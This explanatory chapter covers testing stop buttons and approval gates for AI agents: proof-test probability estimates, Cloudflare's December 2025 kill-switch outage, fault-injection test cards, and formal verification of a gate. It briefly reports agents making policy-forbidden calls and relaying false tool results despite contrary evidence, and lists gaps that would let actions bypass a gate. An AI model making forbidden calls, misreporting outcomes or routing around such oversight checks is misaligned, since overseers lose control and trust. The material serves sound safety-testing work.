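### Why rarely used stops decay

Even a good test result becomes outdated. Suppose the stop button works in January, but in March somebody changes the agent's login and the button's command no longer reaches the agent. Nobody notices because nobody presses the button. This hidden failure lasts until a test or an emergency reveals it.

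The IEC 61508 family of standards, which covers electronic safety systems, has an estimate for this. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the UK's workplace safety regulator, gives a simplified version:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2.

Here λ is the rate of hidden dangerous failures and T is the time between tests. A failure can begin at any point between two tests, so on average it remains hidden for half the interval. For a stop that develops one hidden failure in ten years, λ is 0.1 a year:

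| Test interval | Calculation | Average probability of failure | Just before the next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.1 × 1 / 2 | 5% | About 10% |
| One month | 0.1 × 1/12 / 2 | 0.42% | About 0.8% |

Testing the stop monthly instead of yearly cuts its chance of failing when needed to a twelfth, without any change to its design. This estimate holds only when that chance is small, repairs are quick and real emergencies are much rarer than tests. Otherwise, an emergency will often be the first thing to reveal a failure.

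The test must also cover the whole stop. Suppose the monthly test checks only that the button sends its command, and a full test once a year checks that running payments end too. If the monthly test can detect 0.06 of the 0.1 failures a year, the average is

0.06 × 1/12 / 2 + 0.04 × 1 / 2 = 0.25% + 2% = 2.25%.

Testing the button every hour would still leave 2%. HSE works through a similar case, a valve that gets a full test every four years. Partial tests every three months cut its probability of failure from 3.2% to 1.5%, but no number of partial tests can bring it below 1.4%.

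If a firm tests two backup stops on the same day, both are least dependable at the same time, just before the next test. With yearly tests and a failure rate λ of 0.1 per year, each stop is out of action 5% of the time on average. Multiplying the two averages suggests that both are out of action together 0.25% of the time. Lundteigen and Rausand derive (λT)²/3 for this arrangement, where T is the time between tests, which gives 0.33% because it accounts for the overlap. Testing the stops six months apart would avoid this problem. Shared faults are usually a bigger problem. In an example with three devices, of which two must work, they account for about 87% of the probability of failure when 10% of faults are shared.

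*Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* points out that this average suits hardware better than software. A program doesn't wear out, so a constant chance of failure per use models it more naturally. But passwords expire, permissions change and developers add new kinds of action, so for a software stop λ is mostly the rate of harmful changes around the program. The firm should therefore test its stop after every relevant change as well as every month.

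Assuming a constant chance of failure per use can also mislead if the uses differ. A bug may make every attempt fail for one kind of action and none fail for the others. Years of successful use then provide no evidence about a kind of action that nobody has tried.

### The kill switch at Cloudflare

Cloudflare had an outage of this sort on 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after the one caused by an oversized bot file. It began with a change to the company's firewall, which inspects the contents of web requests for attacks. Engineers were raising the amount it could hold in memory from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites.

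While gradually rolling out the larger limit, engineers found that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle it. No customer traffic depended on the tool, so they turned it off with a kill switch, a function for quickly disabling a rule that causes problems. They had used the kill switch several times before and followed the standard procedure.

Each firewall rule has an action, such as "block", "log" or "skip". The action "execute" runs another set of rules, and the testing tool depended on a rule of this type. Nobody had ever applied the kill switch to one. Cloudflare's account explains what happened next:

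1. The proxy skipped the "execute" rule, as the engineers intended.
2. Because the rule had not run, the proxy never created the object that normally holds its results.
3. A later piece of code tried to store results in that object without checking that it existed.
4. The code failed, and the visitor received an error with status 500 instead of the website.

The bug had been in the code for many years. The kill switch used a configuration system that reaches every server within seconds, with no gradual rollout:

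| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | The change goes out and errors begin |
| 08:48 | It has reached the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automated alerts lead staff to declare an incident |
| 09:11 | Engineers reverse the change |
| 09:12 | All traffic is back to normal |

The errors affected customers who were on Cloudflare's older proxy and used its managed set of firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic. The newer proxy, written in the programming language Rust, didn't have the error. Cloudflare notes that languages with strong type systems prevent this kind of mistake.

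A short test would have found the bug. On a test server with the older proxy and the managed rules, an engineer could have applied the kill switch to one rule of each action type, sent an ordinary request after each, and checked that a normal page came back. The last check is needed because the kill switch did stop the "execute" rule, so a test that checked only for that would have passed.

A gradual rollout would have limited the damage even without this test. Kill switches need an exception to gradual rollout for emergencies, but switching off an internal tool was not an emergency.

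*Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) defends kill switches but notes that every reliability feature adds complexity and can create new ways to fail. It also warns against concluding from two outages close together that Cloudflare had become less reliable. If 12 accidents fall at random over a year, the chance of exactly one in each month is about 0.005%, so clusters are normal.

### A test plan for an AI pipeline

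Waiting for faults to happen is a poor way to test a stop. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous for this, so testers cause them deliberately, a method called fault injection. For the firm's purchasing agent, connected to a test bank account, the plan could be:

| Test | What the tester does | What should happen |
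|---|---|---|
| Stop at every phase | Presses stop while the model is writing, while a manager is deciding, during a payment and during the wait before a retry | No new action starts, and the agent's record shows correctly which payments went through |
| Remove the signal | Disconnects the server that sends approvals | The gate applies its rule for unknown states |
| Delay the signal | Delivers an approval after its deadline | The gate ignores it |
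| Send an invalid state | Sends "maybe", an empty field, or the word "false" as text | The gate treats the state as unknown |
| Restart halfway | Kills the program just after a payment, before it has saved the result | The agent checks with the bank before paying again |

Joshi's November 2026 study of agent harnesses has more detailed test cards, including card S2, which covers stopping. The tester stops the harness before it sends a request, while a reply is arriving, while an approval is open, during a slow add-on script, while a tool is running, and during the wait before a retry. After a stop, no new tool or model request may start, no process may still be running, and the model must receive a true description of what happened. The tester counts requests by sequence number because two events can have the same timestamp.

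Card S1 covers crashes. The tester kills the harness before, during and after a tool call, and again after the second of three results, then restarts it. Every call must have exactly one result, which can be "outcome unknown", or the harness must not continue until a person has settled what happened. Card T5 covers timeouts. The tester runs a command that exceeds its time limit, and the harness must either kill the command and report that it did so, or keep track of the command until it ends.

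Some failures occur only when two events happen at almost the same time, so card S2 repeats the approval and script phases 30 times. That is enough to catch common races but not rare ones. A fault that appears in one stop out of ten has a 4% chance of not appearing in 30 repeats, and one that appears in one out of 100 has a 74% chance. One of Joshi's own stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and the cause remains unknown.

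### Measuring the time to the last effect

Each stop test should measure how long effects continue after the stop. The tester notes when she pressed the button, then checks the bank's records for later payments. When Joshi interrupted the 30-second command after four seconds, the harness reported "aborted" at once, but the last effect came about 26 seconds after the interruption.

The tester must keep watching for longer than the longest action and the longest retry, or she will miss late effects. The slowest stop is more informative than the average. If 300 stops all take effect within ten seconds, the 3/n rule supports the claim that fewer than 1% take longer.

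The measurement has to be taken where the action happens. Xu kept a record at the target system, separate from the log of the software under test, and used it to distinguish between avoiding a repeated action after a crash and correctly determining whether the action had happened. With one recovery step switched off, the software never repeated an action in 100 crashes that came just after the action took effect, but in all 100 it couldn't determine whether the action had happened. With the step switched on, it could every time. A restart test should therefore check both whether the agent paid twice and whether it can determine that it paid.

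The full version, with all the safeguards, handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as the version that failed open. When Xu prevented evidence from being saved, the full version left 75 of 100 actions unfinished rather than mark them complete without a record.

Testers also need proof that the fault occurred, because otherwise a fault that never fired looks the same as one that the gate handled well. Lacking a direct record of whether responses had been lost or delayed, Xu counted 500 trials on each operating system as unknown and ran new ones with receipts for each fault. The test system in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) similarly keeps a separate log of every injected fault, including delayed replies, corrupted data and a reversed verdict from a safety check.

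It can also be hard to tell why an agent failed a test. Suppose the tester makes the bank tool report "payment cancelled" while the payment continues, and the agent tells its user that the payment is cancelled. The agent has passed on false information, but it ignored contrary evidence only if it had seen the real account before it replied. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,191 tests with false information from tools. In 44 of the runs where the agent relied on the false information, it also saw evidence against it. That evidence came before the agent first used the information in 17 runs and afterwards in 27. A better model might help in the 17 cases, while the other 27 need a check before the agent replies.

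### Testing the tests

Joshi calls a test "blind" if it cannot fail, if nobody runs it, or if it covers a mode nobody uses. The harness could run in two modes, but the default tests covered only one. In the other mode, 32 recorded comparisons and six test files had been failing unnoticed while every check that ran passed.

One remedy is to plant mistakes in a copy of the program and see whether the tests catch them. Joshi changed a retry limit from four to three and swapped the order of two results, and the tests caught both changes. If no test catches a planted mistake, a test is missing. A good mistake for the firm to plant is a gate that lets payments through when the approval server is down.

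Another remedy is to check which parts of the program the tests reach. The function that runs Joshi's harness has 62 exits, or points where it can leave or restart its work. A set of 65 recorded scenarios reached 16 of them, and the scripted faults reached 61. The full set of tests reached all 62.

### What a proof covers

Tests check a sample of cases, while formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive search to cover every case within a model. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate whose policy is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, agents without the gate made at least 33 calls that the policy forbade, and none of these calls ran with the gate in place. If the gate refuses a call, it can search for a similar one that keeps the user's intent and prove that the policy permits it. The proof depends on the policy as written,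 so it can't reveal a missing rule.

Khan checked the core of SoundGate, the external gate that stopped the leaks in agent frameworks, against its rules on approvals, rejections, duplicates and cancellations. He used four tools:

| Tool | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verus | A model of the core that handles one request at a time | Proof that the rules hold |
| TLC | The model with requests in every possible order, for up to four runs with three actions each | No violation in about 75 million states |
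| TLAPS | The model with any number of runs and actions | Proof that the rules hold |
| Loom | The actual program, with two threads competing for access | No violation in three test set-ups |

The first three tools examined a model of the core rather than the program that companies would install. To test whether the two match, Khan gave both the same 12 million random operations and found no difference in their answers or internal states after any of them. By the 3/n rule, the chance of a difference is below about one in four million per operation, provided that the operations resemble those in the test. For two runs with two actions each, he also checked every possible operation from all 729 states. He describes these results as evidence from testing, not as a proof that the program matches the model.

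The work uncovered real bugs. In one, an agent could resubmit a held action without the mark showing that it needed approval. The gate released the action but kept the old request, so a later approval would have released the action again. In another, a late rejection made the gate record an action as both released and rejected. Khan fixed both and then planted five mistakes in the core. The comparison with the model caught four. Loom caught the fifth, which mattered only when a decision and a cancellation arrived at almost the same moment.

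The result still depends on several assumptions:

- Every consequential action passes through the gate.
- A repeated action has the same identifying key as the original.
- The compiler, the standard software library, the operating system and the disk work correctly.
- Nobody has stolen the secret that authenticates approvals or taken over the approver's account.

The proofs also don't show that a held action will ever get a decision. Khan therefore added a separate timer that rejects an action after a set time. In a test with a half-second limit, the action stayed rejected even when a valid approval arrived later.

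He used fault injection to test some of the parts that the proofs don't cover. The agent's tools refused to act when the gate had never started and when he killed it during a session. After a restart, the gate still refused to repeat an action it had released before the crash. He also sent it 180,000 malformed messages of eight kinds, and none led to a release. That puts an upper bound of one in 60,000 on the release rate for messages like these, but the bound doesn't cover other kinds of message, which an attacker would look for.

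The comparison between program and model has to run again after every change to the gate's code. The proofs concern only the model, so they would still succeed if a developer introduced a bug into the program.
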